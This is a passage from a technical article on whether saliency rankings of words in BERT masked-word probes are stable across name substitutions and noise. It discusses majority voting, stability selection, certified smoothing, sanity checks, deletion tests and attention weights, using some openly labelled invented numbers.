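where $m$ is the average score, $n_j$ is the name effect and $r_{jk}$ is the run noise. Write $\bar s_j$ for the average over the ten runs with pair $j$ and $\bar s$ for the average over all 50 runs. With $J = 5$ pairs and $K = 10$ runs, two quantities called mean squares summarise the variation:

$$MS_{\text{between}} = \frac{K}{J-1}\sum_j (\bar s_j - \bar s)^2, \qquad MS_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{J(K-1)}\sum_{j,k} (s_{jk} - \bar s_j)^2$$

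The second contains only run noise, because the names stay the same within each group. The first contains both, since the average of ten noisy runs would differ from pair to pair even if the names had no effect. If $\sigma_r^2$ is the run variance and $\sigma_n^2$ the name variance, the expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[MS_{\text{within}}] = \sigma_r^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[MS_{\text{between}}] = \sigma_r^2 + K\sigma_n^2$$

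Suppose the experiment gives a mean square of 0.0050 between name pairs and 0.0010 within them. These numbers are invented. The estimated run variance is then 0.0010, and the estimated name variance is

$$\frac{0.0050 - 0.0010}{10} = 0.0004$$

The standard deviations are about 0.032 for the run noise and 0.020 for the name effect. In a single run with a single pair of names, the total variance is 0.0014, and the name effect accounts for 29% of it. The five-trial design can estimate only the total variance.

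The names seem to matter in this example. If they had no effect and the noise were normal, the ratio between the two mean squares would be 5 or more in only about 0.2% of experiments. The size of their effect is very uncertain, though, because five pairs are a small sample of names. The estimated name variance is 0.4 times the run variance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 4.1.

More runs per pair would hardly narrow this interval. Using ten pairs with five runs each would keep the total at 50 runs and lower the standard error of the name variance from about 0.00035 to about 0.00029. Fifty pairs with five runs each would lower it to about 0.00012 but would require 250 runs.

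The same 50 runs also allow a direct comparison of top-five sets, using 225 pairs of runs with the same names and 1,000 pairs with different names. If runs with the same names share 4.4 words on average and runs with different names share 3.9, changing the names reduces the overlap by half a word beyond the effect of run noise. The ranking has to exclude the names themselves, because they would lower the overlap simply by being different words.

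The experiment would take much less computation with a plain gradient, which needs only one gradient calculation per sentence. Scores are practically identical between runs, so one run for each pair of names is enough, and any variation in the score comes from the names. The result would not carry over directly to SmoothGrad, which averages away some of the local slopes that a new name can change, but it would still show whether BERT's gradients at the other words depend much on the names.

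## What does a majority vote over several trials fix?

Zhou and colleagues kept a word if it ranked in the top five in at least three of five trials. This vote can't separate the name effect from run noise, but it can make the final list depend less on both. The vote works well for words that almost always or almost never rank in the top five, but hardly helps with a word that ranks there about half the time.

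### Clear cases and borderline words

Suppose a word makes the top five with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The word then passes the vote with probability

$$P(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

Zhou and colleagues don't analyse their rule, so this formula and the numbers derived from it are not theirs. The last column of the table shows a majority vote over 25 trials for comparison.

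| Probability of making the top five in one trial | Passes with 3 of 5 votes | Passes with 13 of 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | practically 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

A majority vote pushes every probability other than 0.5 further from 0.5. Extra trials help slowly when the probability is close to 0.5. A word with a 0.55 probability of passing a single trial needs about 270 trials to pass the vote 95% of the time.

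Three of five votes is both a simple majority and 60%, so anyone who adds trials also has to choose which rule to keep. With 25 trials, a majority takes 13 votes and 60% takes 15. A word with a 0.6 probability of getting a vote in each trial passes 85% of the time under the majority rule and 59% under the 60% rule.

The vote's effect on near ties depends on how many words are tied. In the earlier example, four words always make the top five and four others are tied for the last place. Two single runs give the same top-five set 25% of the time. In a five-trial vote, each tied word passes about 10% of the time. No two of them can pass together, because that would take six votes and the five trials supply only five for the last place. The vote keeps only the four certain words in 59% of cases and adds one tied word in 41%. Two such votes give the same list 39% of the time. With 25 trials per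 vote, the lists match about 97% of the time, because the tied words almost never get a majority.

If only two words are tied for fifth place, a majority vote doesn't make the selection more stable. Each of the five trials picks one of the two, so exactly one wins a majority, and each is equally likely to win. Two majority votes therefore agree half the time, just as two single runs do. This holds for any odd number of trials.

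These numbers assume independent trials. Drawing new names at random and adding new noise in each trial roughly meets that assumption, but the result applies only to the kind of names in the pool. Suppose "law" makes the top five with probability 0.9 when the names are common and 0.1 when they are rare. A majority vote over five trials will keep the word 99% of the time with common names and drop it 99% of the time with rare ones. Either result would look very reliable to someone who repeated the vote with similar names. Fixing the random seed causes a similar problem, because every trial then adds the same noise and the vote can't cancel it.

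### How many words pass by chance

The average of 3.4 words per probe that Zhou and colleagues report does not necessarily mean that the trials agree, because some words would pass even if the tool picked five words at random each time. With $n$ candidates, each word would have a probability of $5/n$ of being picked in each trial, and the expected number that pass would be $n \times P(5/n)$.

| Candidate words | Chance that a given word passes | Expected number that pass |
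|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.1 |

Picking at random from 14 candidates would reproduce the reported average of 3.4. The lawyer sentence has 20 candidates if everything counts, including the mask and the special markers, and nine if only ordinary words count. We don't know what the researchers filtered out, so we can't tell whether the average is above or below chance.

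A higher number of surviving words doesn't mean the trials agree more. If each trial picked its words at random from nine candidates, 5.4 words would survive on average, more than the five that survive when all the trials agree perfectly. At most eight words can survive, since each needs three of the 25 votes.

Which words recur, and how often, is more informative. With 15 candidates and random picking, a given word gets at least three votes 21% of the time, at least four votes 4.5% of the time and all five votes only 0.4% of the time. An average sentence would then have 3.1 words that pass with a majority but only 0.06 words with a unanimous vote. Publishing the vote counts would therefore reveal much more than a list of the words that passed. Even a unanimous vote is not quite conclusive for one sentence, because any of the 15 words could get one by chance. A strict correction for this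 divides the usual 5% level by 15, which requires a probability below 0.33%, but a given word has a 0.41% probability of getting all five votes.

Many probes together give stronger evidence. If the picks were random, "than" would pass in about 21% of the 15-candidate probes that contain it. A rate of 80% over hundreds of probes would rule out random picks, even though many probes are rewordings of each other. Zhou and colleagues name "than", "not" and "so" as the top three words but don't report how often each one passes.

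### What gets lost in the vote

Even if BERT relies heavily on the client's name in all five trials, the final list includes no names unless the researcher counts them by role.

Names also take top-five places from other words, which lowers the chance baseline. With 15 candidates besides the names, random picking passes 3.1 words if no name makes the top five, 1.8 if names take one place in every trial, and 0.9 if they take two. The reported 3.4 could therefore be close to chance or well above it, depending on how many places names took, which Zhou and colleagues don't report.

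Related words can split the vote. In the invented results for the lawyer sentence, "lawyer" made the top five in trials 1, 3 and 5, and "law" made it in trials 2 and 4, so "lawyer" narrowly won a majority and "law" did not. Counted as one clue, they would have received all five votes. However, a group is more likely than a single word to win by chance. Five random picks from 15 candidates include at least one of two given words 57% of the time, so the pair would win a majority by luck in 63% of votes. The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the results, because almost any leftover words can seem related afterwards.

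*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* measures a similar problem in prompts that contain the same instruction twice. An importance method can divide the credit between the two copies, so each looks less important than the instruction is. The paper reports that its method, RISE, kept this splitting low in every prompt variant.

The vote also counts only whether a word's score made the top five in each trial. It therefore drops a word that ranks first in two of the five trials and sixth in the other three, but keeps a word that ranks fifth in three trials and last in two.

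More seriously, the vote treats every disagreement as noise. If some pairs of names make BERT respond differently to "lawyer", the vote discards that finding about BERT.

Finally, a majority vote does not remove an error that all the trials share. In the earlier example of a tool that averages too few gradients, token A outranked the more important token B in nearly every run, so a vote would produce the wrong order almost every time. A vote also cannot correct a mistaken assumption about which word the tool explains.

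### Averaging the scores instead

When run noise is the only problem, averaging more noisy copies in a single run works better than a vote. In the earlier invented example, two words have true scores of 0.21 and 0.19. If they compete for fifth place, a SmoothGrad run with 10 copies picks the wrong word 19% of the time, and a vote over five such runs picks the wrong word 4.7% of the time. Averaging all 50 copies together reduces this to 2.3%. The vote makes about twice as many errors with the same computation because it ignores how far apart the two words scored in each run.

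More copies can't reduce the name effect, however, since every copy in a run contains the same names. For that, the researcher has to average each word's score over several pairs of names. With $J$ pairs, $K$ runs per pair, name variance $\sigma_n^2$ and run variance $\sigma_r^2$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_n^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{JK}}$$

The table uses the invented variances from the 50-run experiment, 0.0004 for names and 0.0010 for runs.

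| Name pairs | Runs per pair | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.005 |

Five runs with five different pairs of names give a more precise average than 50 runs with one pair, which supports Zhou and colleagues' decision to use new names in each trial.

Averaging scores across names, like voting, requires the same target word in every sentence. The researcher should also normalise the scores within each sentence and count names by role. Reporting the spread across names next to the average helps distinguish a word with a steady middling score from one that matters a lot with some names and little with others.

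One extreme trial can distort an average. If "law" scores 0.05 in four trials and 0.40 in the fifth, its average is 0.12, and it ranks above a word that scores 0.10 every time. A majority vote is less sensitive to this because each trial can contribute only one vote. A median has the same advantage and keeps more of the information in the scores.

Some software and research averages over other things. Besides SmoothGrad, the library described in *Interpreto* (2025) offers two relatives called SquareGrad and VarGrad. SquareGrad averages squared gradients and VarGrad uses their variance, but both still vary only the noise. *MESD* (2026), which compares the quality of explanations between groups of people, combines several explanation methods instead:

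$$\phi_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_e w_e\,\phi^{(e)}(x)$$

Here $\phi^{(e)}$ contains the normalised scores from method $e$, and the weights $w_e$ are never negative and add up to 1. The paper checks stability by adding Gaussian noise and masking random parts of the input. Combining methods can dilute a flaw that only one of them has. But a gradient and a deletion score measure different quantities, so it isn't clear what their average measures. Combining methods also doesn't address the instability caused by changing names unless the scores are averaged over names too.

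### Stability selection and its error bound

Statisticians have studied votes of this kind for a related problem, picking the few relevant variables out of a large dataset. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method on repeated random draws of half the data and keep the variables it selects in a large share of the draws. They find that about 100 draws are enough in practice.

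They tried this on data about vitamin B2 production in a bacterium, with 115 samples and the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that any relation between the shuffled genes and vitamin production was due to chance. The lasso, a standard selection method, had trouble telling three of the six real genes from the shuffled ones. When the researchers set its strictness by cross-validation, it selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly. When they added further randomness to the lasso, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

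Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a limit on mistakes. If the method selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average and the vote requires a share $\pi$ of the draws, the expected number $V$ of wrongly kept variables satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1} \cdot \frac{q^2}{p}$$

With five words chosen from 15 candidates and a threshold of 3/5, the limit is 5 × 25/15, or about 8.3. The vote can't keep more than eight words anyway, so this limit guarantees nothing. For 12 candidates the limit is 10.4, and for 20 it is 6.3. The limit can exceed one because, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out, it applies to an expected number of errors, not a probability.

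Raising the vote threshold to 0.9 lowers the limit on the expected number of wrong words to 2.1 for the same 15 candidates, and also using a top-three set lowers it to 0.75. The formula is much more useful with thousands of candidates. With 4,088 genes and a threshold of 0.9, a method could select 57 genes per draw, and the expected number of wrong genes in the final list would still be at most one.

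Even with better numbers, the theorem would apply to word rankings only by analogy. It assumes that swapping any irrelevant variables would leave the selection probabilities unchanged, which is unlikely to hold for "of", "the" and a comma in BERT. It also assumes that the method does at least as well as random guessing, which nobody has established for these saliency scores.

Later work removes part of the difficulty. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) notes that the original bound applies to an idealised version of the subsampling, and proposes using both halves of each random split. The bound then holds for any number of splits, even one. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), this approach also has bounds that need neither of the two assumptions above.

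It is also unclear what would count as a wrongly selected word. In a regression, an irrelevant variable has a true coefficient of zero, but almost every word in a sentence has some effect on BERT's loss. *Variable selection with error control* avoids a similar problem by counting the variables that pass despite a low selection probability. In the five-trial vote, for example, if ten words each have a probability of 0.3 of making the top five in a trial, an average of 1.6 of them pass.

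A method closer to stability selection would start with many pairs of names, say 20. The researcher could split them at random into two groups of ten, average each word's scores within each group, record the top five words for each group, and repeat this with new splits. The share of these top-five sets that contain a word would then measure how much its place in the top five depends on the choice of names. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also suggest counting how often at least one of several related variables appears, which would deal with the split between "lawyer" and "law".

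### Voting over noisy copies

SmoothGrad can itself use a vote in place of an average. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, give the highest-scoring inputs a 1 and all others a 0, and average these ones and zeros. They call this Sparsified SmoothGrad. For a top-five set, the score of token $i$ is simply its vote share over $n$ copies:

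$$v_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{token } i \text{ is in the top five for copy } k\big]$$

The score has no threshold, so it distinguishes a narrow majority from a unanimous vote. Extreme gradients can't dominate it.

The main attraction is a guarantee. Levine and colleagues prove that the expected vote share can't change abruptly when the input moves a little. If the input moves by a distance of at most $\rho$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\Phi^{-1}(v_i)$ changes by at most $\rho/\sigma$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. From this they derive a lower limit on the overlap between the old and new top sets. At least three of the top five remain if

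$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(v_{[3]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge v_{[7]}$$

where $v_{[3]}$ and $v_{[7]}$ are the third and seventh largest shares. For example, if the third largest share is 0.90 and $\rho$ equals $\sigma$, the seventh largest must be no more than 0.24.

Another of their results is that, with very many copies and a very small change to the input, a word that makes the top five in at least half the copies is certain to stay in the top ten. This is a much weaker guarantee than a place in the top five, because each copy has only five places and as many as ten words could each take one in half the copies.

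These conditions use exact shares, and estimating them takes a lot of copies. Levine and colleagues allow for a sampling error of

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2m/(1-P)\big)}{2n}}$$

for $m$ inputs and a confidence level $P$. A photograph in their tests has 150,528 inputs, so 50 copies give an error of 0.395 at 95% confidence. Two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the guarantee applied. They therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error to 0.031. A sentence is easier because it has far fewer scores. With 20 tokens, 50 copies give an error of 0.26, and about 1,300 copies give 0.05.

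On ImageNet photographs, ordinary SmoothGrad had no useful guarantee even with 8,192 copies, while the sparsified version did. On smaller photographs, a slightly relaxed form of the sparsified version resisted deliberate attacks clearly better than SmoothGrad and about as well as averaging squared gradients. Levine and colleagues did not test these methods on text.

The guarantee could carry over to small shifts of BERT's embeddings, but it can't realistically cover a change of names. It implies that a word keeps its majority as long as the input moves by less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(v_i)$. With noise of 0.1 and a vote share of 0.9, that distance is 0.13, but the embeddings of two names in the earlier example were about 2.0 apart. Covering 2.0 would take noise of 0.86 even for a word with a vote share of 0.99. The random vector added to each token would then be 17 times as long as the token's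 own embedding, so the certified explanation would be of something close to random input. Changing both names in the lawyer sentence alters four positions, which doubles the distance and the required noise.

### Testing the median

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, turn the count into a statistical test, which they call MeTFA. They make $N$ altered versions of an input, explain each one, and count how often a feature's score reaches a threshold. If the feature's median score were below the threshold, each version would have at most an even chance of reaching it. The probability of reaching it $k$ or more times would then be at most

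$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, 0.5^N$$

when $k$ is at least half of $N$. If this is below 5%, the feature counts as important. A matching test identifies unimportant features, and the rest remain undecided. The researchers find the threshold by dividing all the scores into a high and a low group.

The same sum can test whether a word makes the top five more than half the time. It gives 0.50 for three votes out of five, 0.19 for four and 0.03 for five. Three votes are no evidence that a word usually makes the top five, and only a unanimous vote passes at the 5% level. In the invented results for the lawyer sentence, "than" would count as important and words with no votes would count as unimportant. "Ignorant", "lawyer" and "so", which the majority rule keeps, would be undecided, as would "law", which it drops.

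Gan and colleagues acknowledge that five versions leave too few words with a clear result, so they use ten by default. A word then needs at least nine votes to meet the 5% threshold, because eight or more would occur by chance 5.5% of the time. The threshold applies to each word separately, so a long sentence will still produce occasional false alarms.

A second form of MeTFA estimates a confidence interval for the median and averages only the scores inside it, which discards extreme values that would distort an ordinary average. On photographs, its scores varied 2% to 6% less between runs than SmoothGrad's when the input itself stayed the same, and 5% to 11% less when the researchers also added noise to the input. These gains are small, and SmoothGrad is simpler. For two of three other explanation methods, MeTFA also made the maps slightly worse at identifying the pixels that the classifier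 needed, though the maps did better when the photographs contained noise.

For names, the more useful feature of MeTFA is that the altered versions don't have to come from noise. Gan and colleagues tested it on 100 toxic comments with a recurrent network, giving each word a one-half chance of being replaced by a synonym. The scores varied less with MeTFA than without it. A researcher could instead replace only the names. Gan and colleagues let the predicted class change between versions to imitate real conditions, but a study of names should keep the target word fixed, and preferably the alternative as well, so that all the votes concern the same comparison.

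### Newer methods and changes of names

Recent guarantees for explanations mostly concern small numerical changes. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats an importance map as a set of labels, one for each pixel. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and takes a separate vote for each pixel, keeping the most frequent label. These labels are provably stable under all changes to the image up to a certain size. In a language model, the same approach would be limited by the distance between names, as Sparsified SmoothGrad is.

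*Noiser* (2025), which is designed for language models, adds noise to the embeddings and measures a token's importance by how well the model's prediction withstands it. It limits the noise so that the prediction stays the same, which avoids explaining a different prediction, but it still varies only the embeddings around one fixed sentence.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise earlier guarantees for depending on heavily smoothed classifiers and often being too cautious to be useful. They estimate a "soft" form of stability by sampling, which works with any importance method, and test it on images and text. They also find that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than heavy smoothing. A probability estimated by sampling is weaker than a guarantee for every possible change, but it is closer to what a user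 of a saliency tool needs to know.

Methods that replace words are better suited to names. LIME deletes words to make its altered sentences, and the broken sentences that result can make its scores unstable. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a large language model fill the gaps with fluent text, and reports more stable and more plausible explanations than with random deletions or unrestricted rewriting. The replacements could include other names, so the scores would already reflect a range of names. Researchers would still have to compute separate explanations for each pair of names to measure the effect of changing a name.

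A guarantee for names may be easier to get if we treat them as a list of examples than if we treat them as points in the embedding space. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for circuits by adapting the methods that find them, so that the decision to keep or drop each component provably stays the same after a limited number of edits to the set of examples.

For the lawyer sentence, the examples could be 50 versions with different names. A similar guarantee might then ensure that "lawyer" stays on the list if someone replaces a few of them, no matter how far apart the names' embeddings are. It would not cover a completely new set of names, so the original 50 would have to include the kinds of names that matter.

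## Does a stable ranking show which words the model used?

A tool can pick the same words for every pair of names without ever running BERT. For example, a tool that only highlights common function words would return "than" and "so" for the lawyer sentence whatever the names, and would add "not" wherever a sentence contains it. These are the three words that Zhou and colleagues found at the top for BERT.

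A vote or an average can therefore make a ranking stable without making it faithful. Some researchers have nevertheless measured faithfulness by the agreement between explanations. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, describe one such measure, which compares a model's explanations of the same text in different languages. They object that a model may process two languages differently, in which case faithful explanations should differ too. The same objection applies to names, since a changed ranking is correct if BERT reacts to the name.

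Better evidence comes from changing the model or the sentence and checking what happens.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method produces much the same map for it, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

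They randomised the networks one layer at a time, starting at the output. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, gave practically the same maps however many layers they randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any trained model. The plain gradient's maps did change, as they should.

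With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomising. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape remains in the map. Signs also matter for word rankings, because the toolkit that Zhou and colleagues used reduces each gradient to its norm, which has no sign. A check of that tool should compare the norms themselves, since the gradients could change completely while the ranking of their norms barely changes.

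In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels. The second network memorised the labels of over 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new images. The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad differed substantially between the two networks, so SmoothGrad depends on what the network has learned, at least for images.

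Failing such a test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, as did the plain gradient, so the result depends partly on the task.

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) cites a similar earlier finding for text, that a classifier with random weights could give the same word scores as a trained one. The same check would be easy to run on the probes of Zhou and colleagues. A researcher would load BERT with random weights, fix the target word (because the random model's own top word would be arbitrary) and repeat the vote. If "than" still won as often as before, its ranking would not depend on what BERT has learned about comparisons. If "than" no longer won, the tool would pass the check, but its ranking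 for the trained model could still be wrong.

### Hiding the top words

A deletion test checks a ranking against the model's predictions. If the model needs the top-ranked words, hiding them should change its prediction more than hiding random words does. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of the original prediction and $f(x_{1..k})$ for its probability after hiding the $k$ top-ranked words. A common score, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop over the first $L$ words and over all texts:

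$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x) - f(x_{1..k}) \Big\rangle$$

Text with hidden words is unlike the text a classifier was trained on, so the probability can drop because an important word is missing or simply because the input is unusual. Crothers and colleagues give the example of a positive film review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words". Hiding "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%. Hiding more words raised it again, and it was 94.8% when only "words" was left. In short reviews, hiding just two important tokens moved the model's internal representation far outside the range of ordinary reviews.

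They also compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. For each text, they hid words in order of importance until the predicted label changed, and recorded the share of words hidden. The two models were about equally accurate on a set of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. But on average, they hid 70% of the words before BERT's label changed and 88% before RoBERTa's did. RoBERTa's label never changed in 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

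Crothers and colleagues think it is wrong to read the deletion scores in the usual way, as showing that the explanations of RoBERTa are much less faithful. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so the model is arguably right to keep the same label. They conclude that deletion scores can be used to compare two explanations of the same model but shouldn't be used to compare two models.

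BERT's preference for "more" causes the same difficulty in the probes. If BERT picks "more" almost regardless of the sentence, hiding words will rarely change its choice, and every ranking will score badly. The ratio of the probabilities of "more" and "less" is a better measure.

Masked predictions have one advantage over classifiers here, because BERT was originally trained on sentences with blanks, typically two or three in a sentence of 20 tokens. Hiding one or two words of the lawyer sentence along with the original blank therefore produces an input similar to BERT's training data. Hiding all of the top five words makes six blanks, or 30% of the sentence, and the result is harder to interpret.

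### Training a model to expect blanks

Madsen and colleagues changed the model to make the test fairer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, leaving half the texts in each training batch unmasked. For each of the other texts, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of its tokens at random.

The new training did not reduce average accuracy on whole texts. When every token was masked, leaving only the text's length, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models did about as well as that guess. Madsen and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on similarly masked validation texts. The test texts were consistently within the normal range only with the new training, and even then not for a few datasets at 100% masking.

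They then hid the top tokens in steps of, for example, 10%, and recomputed the scores on the remaining text after each step. The table shows the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for hiding random tokens, as a percentage. Higher is better, and a negative value is worse than random.

| Method | Film reviews | Questions about short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
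| Gradient times input, without sign | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, without sign | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Hiding one token at a time, without sign | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Hiding one token at a time, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

The gradient norm is better than random on both datasets, which is mildly reassuring about the tool Zhou and colleagues used. It does much worse than the best methods on film reviews, partly because it has no sign. Madsen and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad. They also took the gradient with respect to the model's choice of vocabulary entry at each position, so their norm differs slightly from the toolkit's.

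The more stable method can be the less faithful one. In the synonym tests of Yin, Shi and colleagues, the gradient norm was far more stable on film reviews than hiding one word at a time. Here, hiding one token at a time scores higher on faithfulness than the gradient norm, even when the sign of its scores is ignored. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The test may also favour methods that hide tokens, because it hides tokens itself, and the search in the last row optimises the test score directly. The results describe models with special training. Madsen and colleagues couldn't run the same comparison on ordinary fine-tuned models, because masked texts would have been outside those models' normal range. Training BERT further with more blanks could adapt the method to the probes, but the researcher would then be explaining a slightly different BERT.

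### Replacing words instead of hiding them

Another way to avoid holes is to put other words in them. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use BERT to list the words that could plausibly stand at a position. They run the classifier with each candidate and average the results, weighted by how likely BERT considers the candidate:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\; p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

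Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. The word's score is the difference in log-odds between the original prediction and this average.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Blanking out the second comma lowered this to 0.890, so the comma seemed important, but replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Over 500 texts, words that people had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with the new method and 0.175 with blanking. The new method also did better in a deletion test, in which Kim and colleagues again used BERT to replace the top-ranked words.

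Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that this test was biased because BERT supplied the replacement words for both the explanation and the test. They also ran a version of the test that deletes words instead of replacing them. The table shows the results for film reviews, where lower scores are better.

| | Test replaces words | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from replacing each word | 0.492 | 0.473 |
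| Scores from deleting each word | 0.507 | 0.424 |

Each method scored best on the test that altered texts in the same way as the method. Pham and colleagues then used four other tests, including agreement with words that people had marked and sensitivity to randomised weights. They found no evidence that replacing single words was better than deleting them. Deleting one word lowered their classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so more natural replacements could improve little on deletion. When they altered many words at once, as LIME does, natural replacements slightly improved the explanations in tests that retrain the classifier.

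They also found a more basic problem with phrases like "hot air balloons", where BERT can predict each word almost perfectly from the other two. The weighted average then consists almost entirely of the original sentence, so each word scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it.

"Than" could have this problem in the lawyer sentence. Suppose BERT gives "more" a probability of 0.60 with "than" in place and 0.10 with any other word there, and gives "than" a probability of 0.98 at that position. The weighted average for "more" is 0.59, so the score for "than" is 0.06. Replacing "than" with another word would give a score of 3.75. Both scores are correct, but the first measures what "than" adds to what the other words already imply, while a study of whether BERT uses the word needs the second, which measures what happens if "than" is missing.

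### The argument over attention

Attention weights contain no random noise, which makes them useful for producing a stable ranking. Researchers have disagreed about whether these weights explain predictions since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested them in recurrent networks with one attention layer.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of words and about 0 if they are unrelated. Depending on the dataset, the average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for their recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for much simpler networks, which process every word separately before averaging. Jain and Wallace suspect that a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words together before the attention layer, so a weight at one position no longer reflects a single word.

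In their second test, they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights put a lot of attention on "waste". They found very different weights that emphasized "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They argue that if different weights give the same prediction, the original ones can't show that "waste" was responsible for it.

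Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's first result but reject what they infer from the second. A network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace made up new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

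They then checked whether attention was needed. For classifying news topics, fixed equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964 on one dataset), so these tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. For the other datasets, they gave the learned weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently, so the learned weights contained useful information about which words matter. On medical notes about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the learned ones (0.932 against 0.931).

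Jain and Wallace had conceded that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that several explanations could be plausible at once. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much an account must establish to count as an explanation. One plausible account among several is not enough to establish whether BERT used "than".

Neither paper answers this question for transformers, and work from 2025 and 2026 still treats it as open. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) considers raw attention unreliable as a causal explanation but notes that people still use it widely for debugging. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which the heads with the highest weights were not necessarily the most important for the task, and argues that only changing a component can show what it does. *Attention Degradation,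 Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also tests by intervention, shifting 16% to 24% of the attention in left-to-right models and then checking the output.

Others process the weights further. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts attention rollout among the standard methods. For each layer $\ell$ it averages the attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for information that stays at its position, and multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

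$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

This tracks how words mix through the network, but it assumes that attention weights measure how much of each word is mixed in. Like the raw weights, the result is the same whether one wants to explain "more" or "less". *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which avoids this limitation by multiplying each weight by its gradient and ignoring negative gradients.

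### Does BERT know that "than", "not" and "so" matter?

Zhou and colleagues found it sensible that these three words ranked highest. That is a judgement of plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. The function-word tool's ranking would also be judged plausible.

The count itself also favours common words. The invented numbers below, for 480 probes, show how much this could change the order.

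| Word | Probes that contain it | Votes won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| than | 360 | 288 | 80% |
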